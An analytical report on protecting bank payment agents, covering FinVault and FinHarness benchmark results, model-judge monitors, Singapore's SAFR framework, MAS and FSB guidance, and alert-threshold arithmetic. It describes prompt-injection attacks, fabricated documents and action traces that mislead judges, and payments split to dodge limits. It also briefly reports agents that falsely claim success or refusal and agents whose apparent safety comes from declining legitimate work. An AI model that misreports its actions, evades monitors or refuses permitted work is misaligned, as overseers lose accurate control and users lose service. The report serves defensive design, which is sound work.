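Software checks the inputs to the tool call, the resulting change in the system and the context of the conversation to decide whether an attack succeeded. In a loan case, for example, the attack succeeds if the agent approves a loan above the limit that its own lookup returned. This is much better than judging the agent's final message, because an agent can claim to have refused a payment that it sent. But the success rate gives every violation the same weight, whether the agent altered one record or sent money to a sanctioned company.

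Yang and colleagues tested ten models as agents, without extra safeguards:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

These models are no longer the newest, but the differences between them are large. Yang and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low rates partly to the models often asking for clarification instead of acting. They do not report how many legitimate requests each agent completed, so some of the apparent safety may come from completing fewer of them.

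FinHarness also tested three ready-made safety classifiers. Llama Guard 4 caught the most attacks, flagging 61% of them, but it also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks.

### Results for FinHarness

Jia and colleagues ran their main test on 107 harmful and 107 legitimate cases from FinVault, with GPT-4o mini as the agent throughout. They adapted two earlier safeguards, GuardAgent and InferAct, for comparison.

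| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Extra safety instructions | 28.0% | 38.3% |
| Cheaper judge at every step | 26.2% | 35.5% |
| Stronger judge at every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, always with the stronger judge | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| GuardAgent (adapted) | 2.8% | 8.4% |
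| InferAct (adapted) | 0.9% | 8.4% |

GuardAgent and InferAct stopped nearly all attacks but also most legitimate work. FinHarness cut successful attacks from 41 to 16, while approvals fell from 44 to 42.

Using only a stronger judge at every step worked almost as well, with 19 successful attacks. The difference of three attacks could easily be chance. Adding the monitors and feedback to this stronger judge cut successful attacks from 19 to 9, which is better evidence that these components help.

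Jia and colleagues did not remove each component in turn, but they report some figures for each. The query monitor gave a warning in 53 harmful cases and only 3 legitimate ones. The cheaper judge made 19 of the 26 outright blocks. The cascade did a poor job of finding the steps that needed more scrutiny: it sent 19.8% of steps in harmful cases to the stronger judge and 20.3% in legitimate ones. (Blocks cut some harmful runs short, which may hide a difference.)

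The main argument for the cascade is therefore its lower cost. FinHarness called the stronger judge 138 times, compared with 646 when it always used that judge, a 4.7-fold reduction. But it also called the cheaper judge 547 times. If a cheap call costs a tenth as much as a strong one, the total cost falls by a factor of about 3.4. Jia and colleagues counted calls but did not measure the actual cost.

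That saving came with seven more successful attacks. The trade might be acceptable for answering customers' questions, but it is a bad one for payments, because the extra judge calls are likely to cost far less than a single diverted payment.

The choice of stronger judge made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, 13.1% of attacks succeeded and FinHarness approved 35.5% of legitimate requests. On a small set of financial cases from another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, successful attacks fell from 11 to 6 out of 27.

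### One attack in seven still succeeds

The 15.0% figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of payments that go wrong. The main test had only 107 harmful cases, so the true rate for attacks like these could plausibly be between 9% and 23%. On FinVault's full set of 856 harmful cases, 20.1% of attacks succeeded against FinHarness, compared with 24.1% against the cheaper judge alone. FinHarness's advantage over that judge was 4 percentage points on the full set, down from 11 in the main test.

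The results also varied by type of attack. Attacks using fabricated documents succeeded in 7.1% of cases with FinHarness, down from 32.1% with the cheaper judge alone, but direct injection succeeded in 6 of 24 cases, up from 2. In one failure, an agent working on a branch audit read executives' pay data, which was outside the audit's scope. The running total never passed 1.0, so the case was never sent to the stronger judge. A scope check like the one for case K-2051 could have refused this access without any judge. In another failure, the agent altered an audit record, and the stronger judge approved further changes based on the attacker's justification.

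An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but repetition still helps. Only 6.7% of FinVault's attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, yet at least one of eight techniques worked on 26% of the weaknesses. When a payment is blocked, a bank should therefore check the clerk, document or supplier behind it rather than just let the agent retry.

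Changing the agent's model may help more than adding a harness. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Haiku 4.5 without a harness than against GPT-4o mini with one, although the two tests used different numbers of cases. Nobody appears to have tested FinHarness around a more resistant agent, so it is unclear how much protection it would add.

### Most legitimate requests failed without the harness

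With no harness, GPT-4o mini approved only 44 of the 107 legitimate requests. It refused some of the others and left some unfinished. If the supplier agent performed like this on 200 invoices a day, staff would have to handle about 118 of them, and the bank could reasonably question whether the agent was worth using.

The low starting point may also hide how much FinHarness disrupts legitimate work, because stopping a case lowers the approval rate only if the agent would otherwise have approved it. The published figures imply that the harness's judges stopped about 20 of the 107 legitimate cases, but most of those would probably have failed anyway. An agent that normally completed 95% of its work could lose far more than the reported two percentage points. A bank should run the harness in shadow mode on its own invoices to measure the loss before relying on that figure.

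False blocks can weaken security as well as slow work. OpenAI reports that developers frustrated by constant permission requests switch to unrestricted modes or write rules that allow almost anything. Bank staff have fewer ways to switch off a control, but they may ask for broader exemptions or make urgent payments without the agent.

### Checking before or after the action

Jia and colleagues compared running the same judges before and after each tool call. When the stronger judge checked every call before it ran, 17.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 38.3% both when it checked afterwards and when there was no judge. A check after the call can still stop the next step, but it cannot undo a payment that has already been sent.

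Checking afterwards did let the agent complete more legitimate requests (43.9% instead of 36.4%), probably because the judge could see what each call had returned. With FinHarness itself, the agent completed 46.7% when checks came afterwards and 39.3% when they came before. Irreversible actions have to be checked before they run, so the bank has to give up some of this accuracy for them.

Suppliers can usually tolerate the delay from an inline check. FinHarness made about 3.2 judge calls per case, so if each call took two seconds, the check would add about six seconds to the payment of an invoice that is due in days. That delay could be a problem for card payments or for a customer waiting on the phone. A check that runs after the action adds no delay, but it may come too late. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each run within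 30 minutes of completion. An instant payment could reach the payee and be moved on in that time.

Inline checks also cost more to operate, because they need enough capacity for the busiest hour. If the judge is unavailable, the bank has to choose between stopping payments and letting them through unchecked. After-the-fact checks can run overnight, cover only a sample and examine the whole trace. They can also find patterns across cases that no check on a single call can reveal, such as the slow collection of customer records.

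Exempting harmless tools can reduce the overhead of inline checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar check for a coding agent, in which file reads and searches skip the judge because they cannot change anything. A bank should not copy this exemption for customer data, because reading the data may itself be the harm. It can instead apply a quick scope rule to every read and have a model judge review the unusual ones afterwards.

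### One language model judging another

A model judge can assess things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a request makes sense for the task. But it can make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that this similarity increases as models become more capable. In FinHarness's main test, the agent and the cheaper judge were the same model, and the stronger judge came from the same developer.

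A separate problem arises when a model reviews its own action within the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier output. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that followed an injected instruction. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Presenting the action in a fresh conversation mostly avoided the problem, even when the model was told that it had produced the action. So a bank should not count the payments agent's answer to "Are you sure this is safe?" as a check.

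An attacker can also try to mislead the judge. *ScopeJudge* (2026) explains that showing the judge more of the trace helps it understand what is happening, but also exposes it to tool results that may contain text an attacker wrote. Anthropic removes both the agent's own messages and the tool results from what its judge sees. In its tests, including them made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

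FinHarness gives its judges selected earlier steps, including their results. This helps with fabricated documents but makes the judges easier to manipulate. For a supplier payment, a bank could give the judge the clerk's request, the proposed payment and a few fields from the verified register, and leave out the invoice text.

Anthropic tested a similar judge, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

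Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test that compared a newer version of the judge with 1,053 paid testers, who each received one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. This suggests that a good judge can catch more dangerous commands than an inattentive human, though the figures are the vendor's own and the testers had nothing at stake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

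### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

For many payments, the payment system can refuse any instruction without a matching approval, so the bank does not need a model to decide whether someone agreed. If a judge model mistook a vague sentence for consent, the payment system would still block the payment.

FinVault supports this approach, because if software can establish after the call that a loan exceeded the limit, similar software could have refused the loan before the call. The same applies to a transfer that follows a sanctions match. FinHarness's tool monitor already detects some of these signs, but its scores only determine which judge is used and inform that judge's decision, so even the highest score cannot block a payment that the judge labels "safe".

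The main objection is that fixed rules cannot recognise every harmful action. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested rules and model judges on commands for cloud and software systems. Extra handwritten rules raised overall accuracy from 48% to 56%, but did not improve it for threats where the harmful and legitimate commands looked the same. Model judges reached about 84%.

This is a good argument against relying only on rules that look for suspicious text. It is weaker against a bank's payment rules, which can check a payment against the bank's records. Two payment instructions may be identical except for the account number, but only one number matches the confirmed entry in the register. This check works as long as the agent cannot confirm its own edit to the register, and the sequence rule for changed bank details stops it from doing so.

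Some harmful payments will still pass. For example, an invoice for work that was never done can have a genuine supplier, a confirmed account and a valid approval. A model judge is worth adding because it might notice that the invoice's description does not match the purchase order.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a failed mechanical check should always override a judge's approval. His evidence comes from systems that rewrite prompts rather than systems that make payments. In one relevant failure, a change left the judge with no scoring instructions, and the software replaced its unreadable answers with a default score. The measured error fell slightly, so the system adopted the broken version.

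A payments system should therefore hold a payment when the judge's answer is missing or unreadable. The judge should be able to hold a payment that satisfies every fixed rule, but not to remove a hold that a rule has imposed.

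## Authorising payments by agents: Singapore's SAFR framework

FinHarness checks whether a proposed call looks safe. Before a bank lets an agent make payments, it must also decide which payments the agent has authority to make, who approves the rest and what records to keep. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) is a framework for these decisions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, published it with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, counts eight industry members behind the 22-page paper, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

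By his account, the paper starts from three gaps in how firms control agents. Model-risk teams check a system before deployment and auditors check it afterwards, but nobody checks at the moment of action. When an agent does refer something to a person, the referral is typically "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Each institution has also built its own safeguards, which do not work with those of other institutions. SAFR adds a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution.

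### The governance envelope

The checkpoint works from a "governance envelope". A law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, describes this as one structured record that sets out the agent's intended action, its reason for that action and the supporting evidence. The fields include the action itself and an "action trace", which lists the tool calls the agent made, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. For the supplier agent, an envelope might look like this (the case is invented):

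| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | Supplier agent 2 |
| Action | Pay £1,200 to the caterer's registered account |
| Reason | The caterer's invoice falls due on Friday |
| Evidence | The purchase order and delivery record match the invoice |
| Action trace | Opened the invoice, looked up the caterer, fetched the purchase order and delivery record, compared the amounts |

If the agent fills in the envelope, a manipulated agent can fill it in falsely. Boksic reports that the SAFR paper acknowledges that a sophisticated injection could produce a fabricated trace with no internal contradictions. For example, the agent might claim to have fetched a delivery record that does not exist. Comparing parts of the envelope with each other would not reveal the fabrication, but comparing the trace with the tool layer's own log would. Boksic recommends keeping such an independent log. His employer, Treblle,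 sells software that produces one, but the advice is sound whoever supplies the log, and the gate that Guda and colleagues built already writes one.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to connect an agent to the checkpoint. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the calls that an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway captures the actual payment instruction, including the account number, but may not capture the agent's reason for the payment. Native integration supplies the reason but depends on the agent's record being truthful. For payments, a bank could take the action and the trace from the gateway and only the reason from the agent.

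Either way, the payment system's rule against unapproved instructions should also cover any that have no matching decision from the checkpoint.

### Agent identity

The checkpoint first matches the proposed action to a registered agent and verifies it against that agent's registry entry. It evaluates nothing else until this succeeds.

The identity check works only if each agent has its own credential. Boksic points out that two agents, or an agent and a developer testing the same connection, may look identical in the logs, and a registry cannot tell them apart. Shared service accounts cause this problem. The check also doesn't show whether an agent is behaving properly, because a supplier agent manipulated by prompt injection still has its registered identity.

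A bank can register the agents it runs, but a customer's shopping assistant comes from outside the bank. The bank therefore has to establish that the assistant works for the customer and what the customer allowed it to buy. An IMF note on agents in payments discusses identity frameworks and mandate-based authorisation as emerging responses, and Mastercard promotes its Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent schemes for purchases made by agents.

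### The controls repository

The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which come from internal policies, regulations, product terms and mandates. A mandate sets out what a particular agent may do. Akka, a company that sells software for running agents, describes mandates as "bounded, machine-readable authority". A list of supplier numbers with a maximum amount would fit that description, but "pay routine suppliers" would not, because software cannot determine which suppliers are routine.

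SAFR divides the controls into generic and AI-specific ones. Generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, give a definite result. The supplier agent's payment limit is one example. AI-specific controls assess matters such as the quality of the evidence and the integrity of the envelope, and their results are often probabilistic. An example is a model's estimate of whether the invoice supports the payment.

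Akka calls the engine that applies these controls deterministic, and the engine may always give the same outcome for the same scores. But the same invoice could still get different outcomes, because a model could score it differently on two occasions. That is another reason to rely on generic controls to prevent anything that must never happen.

The rulebook needs protection because if someone raises the supplier agent's limit from £10,000 to £100,000, later payments between those amounts will look properly authorised. Changing a control should therefore require two people, neither of whom can act through the agent.

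### Three payments and four outcomes

The disposition engine compares each proposed action with the controls and returns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. SAFR leaves each institution to set the limits. Suppose the supplier agent's mandate lets it pay registered suppliers at confirmed accounts if the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record. It may pay up to £10,000 by itself, and a manager must approve anything larger.

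The £1,200 payment to the caterer is within the mandate. The agent is registered, the account is confirmed and the documents match, so the engine returns "auto-execute" and the payment goes out with no human involvement.

The next invoice is from a builder, for £40,000. The supplier and account are in order, but the amount is above the £10,000 limit, so the engine returns "escalate". It holds the payment and sends the case to a manager. If the bank had made the limit absolute, the engine would have returned "deny", and a clerk would have had to prepare the payment from scratch. Escalation is quicker, but the manager starts from the agent's version of the facts.

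An agent could also try to clear the builder's invoice by proposing four payments of £10,000, each within the limit. FinVault lists this kind of split as a harmful outcome. The bank therefore needs a further control on the total paid against one invoice, and the engine needs access to records of earlier payments to apply it.

The last invoice is for £600, from a locksmith who is not in the register. The mandate covers only registered suppliers, so the engine returns "deny". The agent can ask staff to register the locksmith, and once they have verified the account by telephone, it can propose the payment again. A bank could instead escalate payments to new payees, but that seems riskier. A manager who sees a plausible invoice for a small sum may approve the payee and the payment together, based on a document that an attacker could have written.

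None of these payments leads to "observe", the outcome in which the action goes ahead and the engine flags it for monitoring. The bank might choose "observe" if the caterer's invoice were 30% higher than usual. But the money would leave just as it would under "auto-execute", so the flag may help the bank find a mistake but not recover the money. "Observe" suits actions that staff can reverse better.

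The "observe" setting is also useful for trying out a new control. For example, a bank could set a rule about unusually large invoices to "observe" for a month, count how many proper payments it flags, and only then switch it to "escalate". Existing payment rules should stay in force during the trial.

All four outcomes leave some monitoring work for later:

| Outcome | What happens to the payment | Work left for later |
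|---|---|---|
| Deny | It does not go out | Look for repeated attempts, and find out why the agent proposed them |
| Escalate | It waits for a person | Check the quality of approvals, and follow up cases nobody has answered |
| Auto-execute | It goes out | Check a sample, and look for patterns across payments |
| Observe | It goes out with a flag | Review every flagged payment |

"Observe" creates the most urgent work because the engine has already found something that needs review. If nobody reads the flags, "observe" is the same as "auto-execute". Denials are easy to neglect because no money has moved, but five denied payments to slightly different accounts could be the first visible sign of an attack.

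### Weighing the risk of an action

Boksic lists five factors that calibrate the engine: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of any effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. These suit payments better than MI9's Agency-Risk Index, which omits the amount and whether it can be recovered.

How a bank combines the factors matters a lot. Suppose it scores each from 0 to 3, with 3 the most worrying, and takes the average:

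| Factor | Builder, £40,000 | Locksmith, £600 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 |
| Financial materiality | 3 | 0 |
| Effect on customers | 0 | 0 |
| Regulatory sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Novelty or anomaly | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The two payments have the same average but need different checks. Somebody should confirm that the builder did £40,000 of work and that the locksmith's account belongs to the locksmith. If the bank escalated only payments averaging above 1.5, this score would trigger neither check.

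It is safer to let certain factors trigger a hold alone or in pairs, such as "irreversible and new". The engine should also show the reviewer which factor caused the hold. A new agent has too little history for the novelty factor to work, but a simple list of payees the bank has paid before can partly make up for this.

### The audit log

The audit log is an append-only, tamper-evident record of every decision the checkpoint makes. Each entry includes the envelope, the mandate, the outcome, the rules behind it and how long each stage took. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper calls for the log to be independent of anyone with an interest in how people describe events afterwards, so the agent cannot write it.

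The log records only the checkpoint's decisions, so a bank needs to match it against the payment system's records every day. A payment with no matching decision suggests a bypass or a stolen credential. Two payments that match the same decision suggest a duplicate, perhaps because the agent retried after a slow response.

SAFR is less helpful for out-of-scope reading. Fintech News Singapore says the framework targets agents that act, such as by initiating payments, submitting trading orders, approving credit or settling insurance claims. The action trace lists the data that the agent retrieved before proposing such an action, so a bank can compare those reads with the task. But an agent that opens 500 customer files and then proposes nothing may never produce an envelope. A gateway could also send every read through the checkpoint, though the bank could not ask a person to approve each one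 and would still need scope checks like those for case K-2051.

### The payments and treasury case study

The SAFR paper includes a case study on payments and treasury operations (managing the firm's own cash). According to Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, autonomous agents can execute routine transactions within predefined mandates, which improves efficiency and reduces operational friction. The other case studies cover wealth management, where agents review documents and write structured assessments, and client engagement, where they draft material for staff.

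Fintech News Singapore reports that the examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Neither account specifies which of these firms ran the payments case, which transactions counted as routine or what limits applied. They also give no measured results, such as the share of payments the engine escalated or the number of bad payments it stopped.

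Without such figures, the claimed gain in efficiency is plausible but unsupported. A checkpoint that sent half of all payments to a manager could easily slow a treasury team down. "Applied" could also mean either that real money moved or that a firm mapped an existing product onto SAFR's components. MAS expects further industry pilots and sandbox experiments through its new Future of Finance Institute. A useful pilot would report how many payments received each outcome, how many bad payments planted as tests got through, and how long escalated payments waited.

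### How SAFR relates to MAS's own guidelines

SAFR is an industry proposal. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance. MAS does not run a SAFR service, so each institution has to build or buy the components. A bank in Singapore can ignore SAFR without breaking any rule, and adopting it does not prove that the bank meets MAS's expectations.

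Those expectations are in a separate document, the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Institutions should meet them in two phases:

| From | Sections | Main content |
|---|---|---|
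| 7 October 2027 | 3 and 4 | Responsibilities of the board and senior management; systems and policies for identifying AI and assessing its risks |
| 7 October 2028 | 5 and 6 | Controls over the whole life of an AI system, including testing, monitoring and human oversight; staff skills and technical infrastructure |

(The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives the later date as 8 October, but The Business Times, Digital Policy Alert and Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* all give 7 October.)

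MAS therefore does not expect monitoring until the later phase, two years after it issued the guidelines. That may be reasonable for a bank that has to catalogue hundreds of existing models, but a bank that deploys a new payments agent needs to monitor it from the agent's first payment.

The first phase can still help with monitoring. The Straits Times reports that the inventory of AI systems should record each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it, and that risk assessments should cover how much autonomy the system has. A SAFR registry needs much of the same information, so a bank could use one list for both. If the list gives "match invoices" as an agent's only approved use, a payment from that agent is an obvious reason for an alert.

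The guidelines ask for controls in proportion to risk. A basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough for drafting emails or summarising meeting notes, but credit decisions require much more. A payments agent would presumably need some of the strictest controls, but the press accounts contain no specific rule for one, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. Institutions also remain accountable for AI from outside suppliers. If an institution cannot bring the risk within its own tolerance, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

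### The FSB's triggers for human approval

The FSB is closer to SAFR on when a person should step in. It published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and a final version with twelve practices on 15 October. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the draft suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

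"Risk-based" is an improvement if banks consider more than the payment amount when they assess risk. A £10,000 threshold would stop the builder's payment but not the locksmith's.

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports the FSB's proposal that the intensity of oversight should depend on how material and risky the use is, how autonomous and complex the AI is, and how well people can explain its workings. These are mostly properties of a use or a system, while SAFR's five factors describe a single action. A bank can use the FSB's list to set the mandate and SAFR's factors to judge each payment under it. For example, the bank might set a limit of £10,000 for an agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps and £1,000 for one that plans its own steps. A £5,000 payment would then go out automatically from the first agent but need a manager's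 approval from the second.

The FSB also withdrew its draft advice that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and consider adapting their human-resources controls to agents. Some of those controls work for agents, such as separate logins, spending limits and a rule that nobody approves their own payment. But the comparison with employees fails when a bank decides how far to trust an agent. A manager may reasonably raise a clerk's limit after two years of good work, because the clerk is likely to show the same judgement with larger sums. An agent's 10,000 correct payments are weaker evidence, because the agent may never have encountered an injected instruction while making them.

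PYMNTS quotes the final report as saying that agents' capabilities can also change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". The bank should therefore review an agent's mandate when the agent gains a new tool, and perhaps lower its limit until the bank has seen how it uses the tool.

The FSB's practices are not binding, but Linklaters, a law firm, expects that supervisors may come to use them to assess compliance with existing duties. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, leads the FSB's work on AI (FSB, 2026), so the two bodies are likely to reach similar conclusions, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be.

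### Whether reviewers can judge the escalated cases

SAFR, the MAS guidelines and the FSB's practices all rely on people at some point. The FSB's draft warned that an agent might stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. Escalation gives staff time to intervene because it holds the payment for review, but it does not make the reviewer better at recognising a bad payment.

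There are good reasons to doubt that managers will catch bad payments. In Anthropic's test on planted commands, the paid testers caught fewer than one in seven. Those were coding tasks with nothing at stake, so a bank manager who is responsible for the money may do much better. But managers learn from experience to approve too readily. If one escalated payment in 500 is bad, approving every payment is the right decision 99.8% of the time. Investigating a held payment also delays a supplier, who will complain, while a bad approval may stay hidden for months.

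The share of correct decisions is therefore a useless measure of reviewers' performance. A bank can instead plant bad payments among the escalated ones and set the payment system to block them even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 30 out of 40, their detection rate is 75%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. The planted payments should include both changed account numbers and invoices for work that nobody did, because reviewers may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other.

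The audit log can also help, because it records how long each stage took. A manager who approves a £40,000 payment four seconds after opening it has not read the documents. To detect this, the bank must record when the manager opened the payment, because one that took three hours to approve may have spent nearly all of that time in a queue.

The reviewer's task matters at least as much. "Has the site manager confirmed that the roof is finished?" is a better question than "Approve this payment?", which encourages a yes, because the reviewer needs a fact from outside the agent's explanation and cannot answer by rereading the envelope. The screen should show the payee, account and amount from the payment instruction itself, and put the agent's stated reason last.

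Longer runs will make review harder. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours, but said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. If an agent proposes a payment after three hours of work, a mistake may come from a document it read in the first ten minutes, and a manager is unlikely to find that document in a trace of several hundred steps. The bank can make review manageable by having software trace each payment detail to its source, so the manager can see, for example, that the account number came from an email and not from the register.

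The Asian Banker reads the FSB's draft as pointing banks towards using AI to monitor other AI as human oversight reaches its limits. A judge model could help by putting the most suspicious cases at the top of the queue and marking contradictions in the documents. But if it also released the cases it classified as safe, it would replace the human approval that the bank had decided was necessary.

The simplest way to improve review is to escalate fewer cases, since every team can properly examine only a limited number. Software can determine whether an account is confirmed or an invoice matches its purchase order, so people should not spend time on either. Managers then have more time for questions such as whether the builder finished the roof.

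## Setting alert thresholds: a worked example for a payments agent

Because reviewers' time is limited, a bank should work out how many alerts a threshold will produce before it switches a monitor on. In this example, a larger version of the supplier agent makes 50,000 tool calls a day, in 2,000 runs of 25 calls each. One call in 100,000 is bad. A monitor scores every call and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. At that threshold, its detection rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 1%. A clerk spends half an hour on each alert, which costs the bank £20. All the numbers are illustrative.

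### Five hundred false alerts a day

The agent makes half a bad call a day on average, and the monitor flags 95% of them. That gives 0.475 true alerts a day, or about one every two days. Nearly all the other calls are harmless, and 1% of 50,000 is 500 false alerts a day. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, precision is:

precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 500) ≈ 0.095%

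Clerks would close about 1,050 false alerts for every true one. This would take 250 hours of work and cost £10,000 a day, and would need about 36 full-time staff.

Catching every bad call would raise precision only from 0.095% to 0.1%. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. To reach 10% precision, the monitor can raise only nine false alerts for each true one, or about 4.3 false alerts a day, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.0086%.

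| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.095% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.94% | 25 |
| 0.0086% | 4.3 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 49% | 0.5 |

The table uses a 95% detection rate at every threshold, which is optimistic because a higher threshold usually misses more bad actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for runs in which an agent falsely claims success. The detector caught 72% of these runs when it flagged 10% of all runs, but only 51% when it flagged 5%.

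The same arithmetic limits intrusion detection in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that any method could achieve that rate and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He also argued that a security officer who received 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones would soon stop paying attention. Axelsson assumed these figures rather than measuring them, but the arithmetic also applies to language models.

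Newer monitors have the same problem. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged agents' runs flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the harmless ones. The paper presents the resulting precision of about 60% as the result at a realistic base rate, but 8.1% of the runs in its test set were rogue. If each bad call by the payments agent falls in a different run, only one run in 4,000 is bad. The same judge would then raise about 112 false alerts a day, with a precision of 0.4%.

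### Alerts per call and alerts per run

A false positive rate of 1% per call can still disrupt many runs, because each run contains 25 calls. If false alerts are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is 1 − 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or about 22%. A monitor that stopped the run at any alert would therefore interrupt about 444 of the day's 2,000 runs by mistake. To interrupt only 1% of them, the false positive rate per call would have to be about 0.04%.

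*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes an experiment that ran into this problem. Raghav trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict when an agent under pressure from another agent was about to reveal a secret. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls in test runs of one model. But those runs averaged about 20 scored calls each, so halting on any alarm would have stopped most harmless runs.

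False alerts may also cluster, because one odd invoice can trigger an alert on every call in its run. In the extreme case, the day's 500 false alerts would all come from just 20 runs, or 1% of the total. So the bank should measure the false-alert rate per run instead of calculating it from the rate per call. It should also combine the alerts from each run into a single case, so that a clerk reads the invoice only once.

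In theory, adding a second monitor could cut false alerts to about five a day. If two independent monitors each had a 1% false positive rate and both had to flag a call, only 0.01% of harmless calls would raise an alert. Detection would fall to about 90%, but precision would rise to about 8%.

Real monitors are rarely independent. Raghav found that adding a second check, which read the text, did not solve his false-alarm problem. Language models also tend to make the same errors as each other. A model's assessment of the invoice and a software check on the account number's source are more likely than two language models to fail in different cases.

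### Hard limits

Some actions are forbidden however normal they look, so the bank does not need statistics to detect them. If the payments agent never needs the salary table, any attempt to read it breaks the rules. The same goes for a payment to an unapproved payee, or one above the amount the agent may pay without approval. The database or payment system can refuse the call. Staff should still receive an alert, because legitimate work should not produce such an attempt.

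Axelsson calls this approach policy detection, as opposed to anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual. He warns designers against any rule with even a remote chance of triggering on harmless activity. This suggests testing a hard limit by asking whether legitimate work could ever break it.

"No more than 20 purchase orders per invoice" is a poor hard limit, because a legitimate invoice that covers sixty orders would break it. The number 20 is a statistical threshold, so exceeding it should lead to a review rather than a refusal. "Only purchase orders listed on the invoice" works much better as a hard limit. A cap on payments should apply only to those made without approval, because the bank has to pay some large invoices.

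Banks also use fixed rules to monitor customers' transactions for money laundering. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026) says that such rules are clear and easy to implement but often produce many false positives. One of its examples is an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. Hard limits on the agent should cause far fewer false alarms, because the agent may never pay an unapproved payee, whereas a customer may legally deposit €11,000 in cash.

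Hard limits can still block a proper payment, for example when the bank has forgotten to add a supplier to the approved list. Staff should record each mistaken refusal and correct the list, since raising the alert threshold would not prevent these refusals.

### When a review is worth its cost

A call that the hard limits permit might still be bad. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. For payments, the bank can compare the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent.

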